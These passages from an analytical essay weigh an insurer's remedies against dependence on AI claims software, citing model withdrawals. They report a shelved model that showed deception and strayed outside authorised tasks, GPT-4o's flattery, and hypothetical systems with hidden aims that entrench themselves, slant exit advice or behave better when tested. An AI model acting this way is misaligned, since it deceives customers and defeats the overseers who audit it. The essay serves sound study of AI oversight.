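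The withdrawal shows that a government can take a closed model away from its customers without showing that the model has harmful aims, and that the vendor may have no choice. Anthropic and its customers bore the immediate losses. The withdrawal also offers some reassurance that closed models can be removed quickly. It didn't test self-entrenchment, though, because nothing suggests either model tried to stay in service.

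Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

No customer had built anything on the model, because it had not been released. OpenAI bore the losses, in delayed sales and wasted work, until it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Removing a model before release disrupts customers least, and only the developer can do it, because outsiders usually don't have the model yet.

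The decision is evidence that a vendor will give up revenue over a failed alignment test, but weaker evidence that a vendor would check whether its model has a hold on customers. Deception and unauthorised actions can embarrass a company and drive customers away, so OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons to catch them. The sycophantic update to GPT-4o is a closer comparison, because users liked it and OpenAI withdrew it only once the flattery had become obvious, though a slight bias against rivals might never become obvious.

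### Useful protection or false assurance?

The insurer has good reason to adopt these remedies without first settling the difficult question of what caused its dependence on the software. They are useful against vendors, whose motives for keeping customers are well documented. A customer that can leave easily also has more reason to monitor the system, which could reveal faults of every kind. Even a system with an aim of its own loses much of its influence if a tested replacement is ready and staff still know how to do the work.

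The opposing worry is that the insurer might have a low exit fee, a complete export and two suppliers, and wrongly conclude that it was free to leave. Its claims system could still be slanting the advice it used to decide whether to leave. Regulators could make the same mistake, because they can count fees and connections between data centres far more easily than they can measure a model's influence on a manager.

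A version of this danger appears in Burnat and Davidson's example, where the customer stops monitoring under strong audits. That is sensible in the model because the audits have eliminated the harm, but if the auditors had missed something, nobody else would be looking. Burnat and Davidson also assume that more monitoring always produces more evidence, which may not be true of a system that behaves better when it recognises a test. They warn, too, that audits can become a formality in which both auditor and vendor benefit from the appearance of rigour.

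These remedies can give false assurance if the system has hidden aims, but they are still worth having. Without them, an insurer would be just as exposed to those aims and more exposed to its vendor. The risk of false assurance is greatest when a remedy relies on the system itself, such as when the claims system writes the migration plan. The system's aims don't affect the result if the vendor exports the records directly from its database or if staff process a week of claims by hand.
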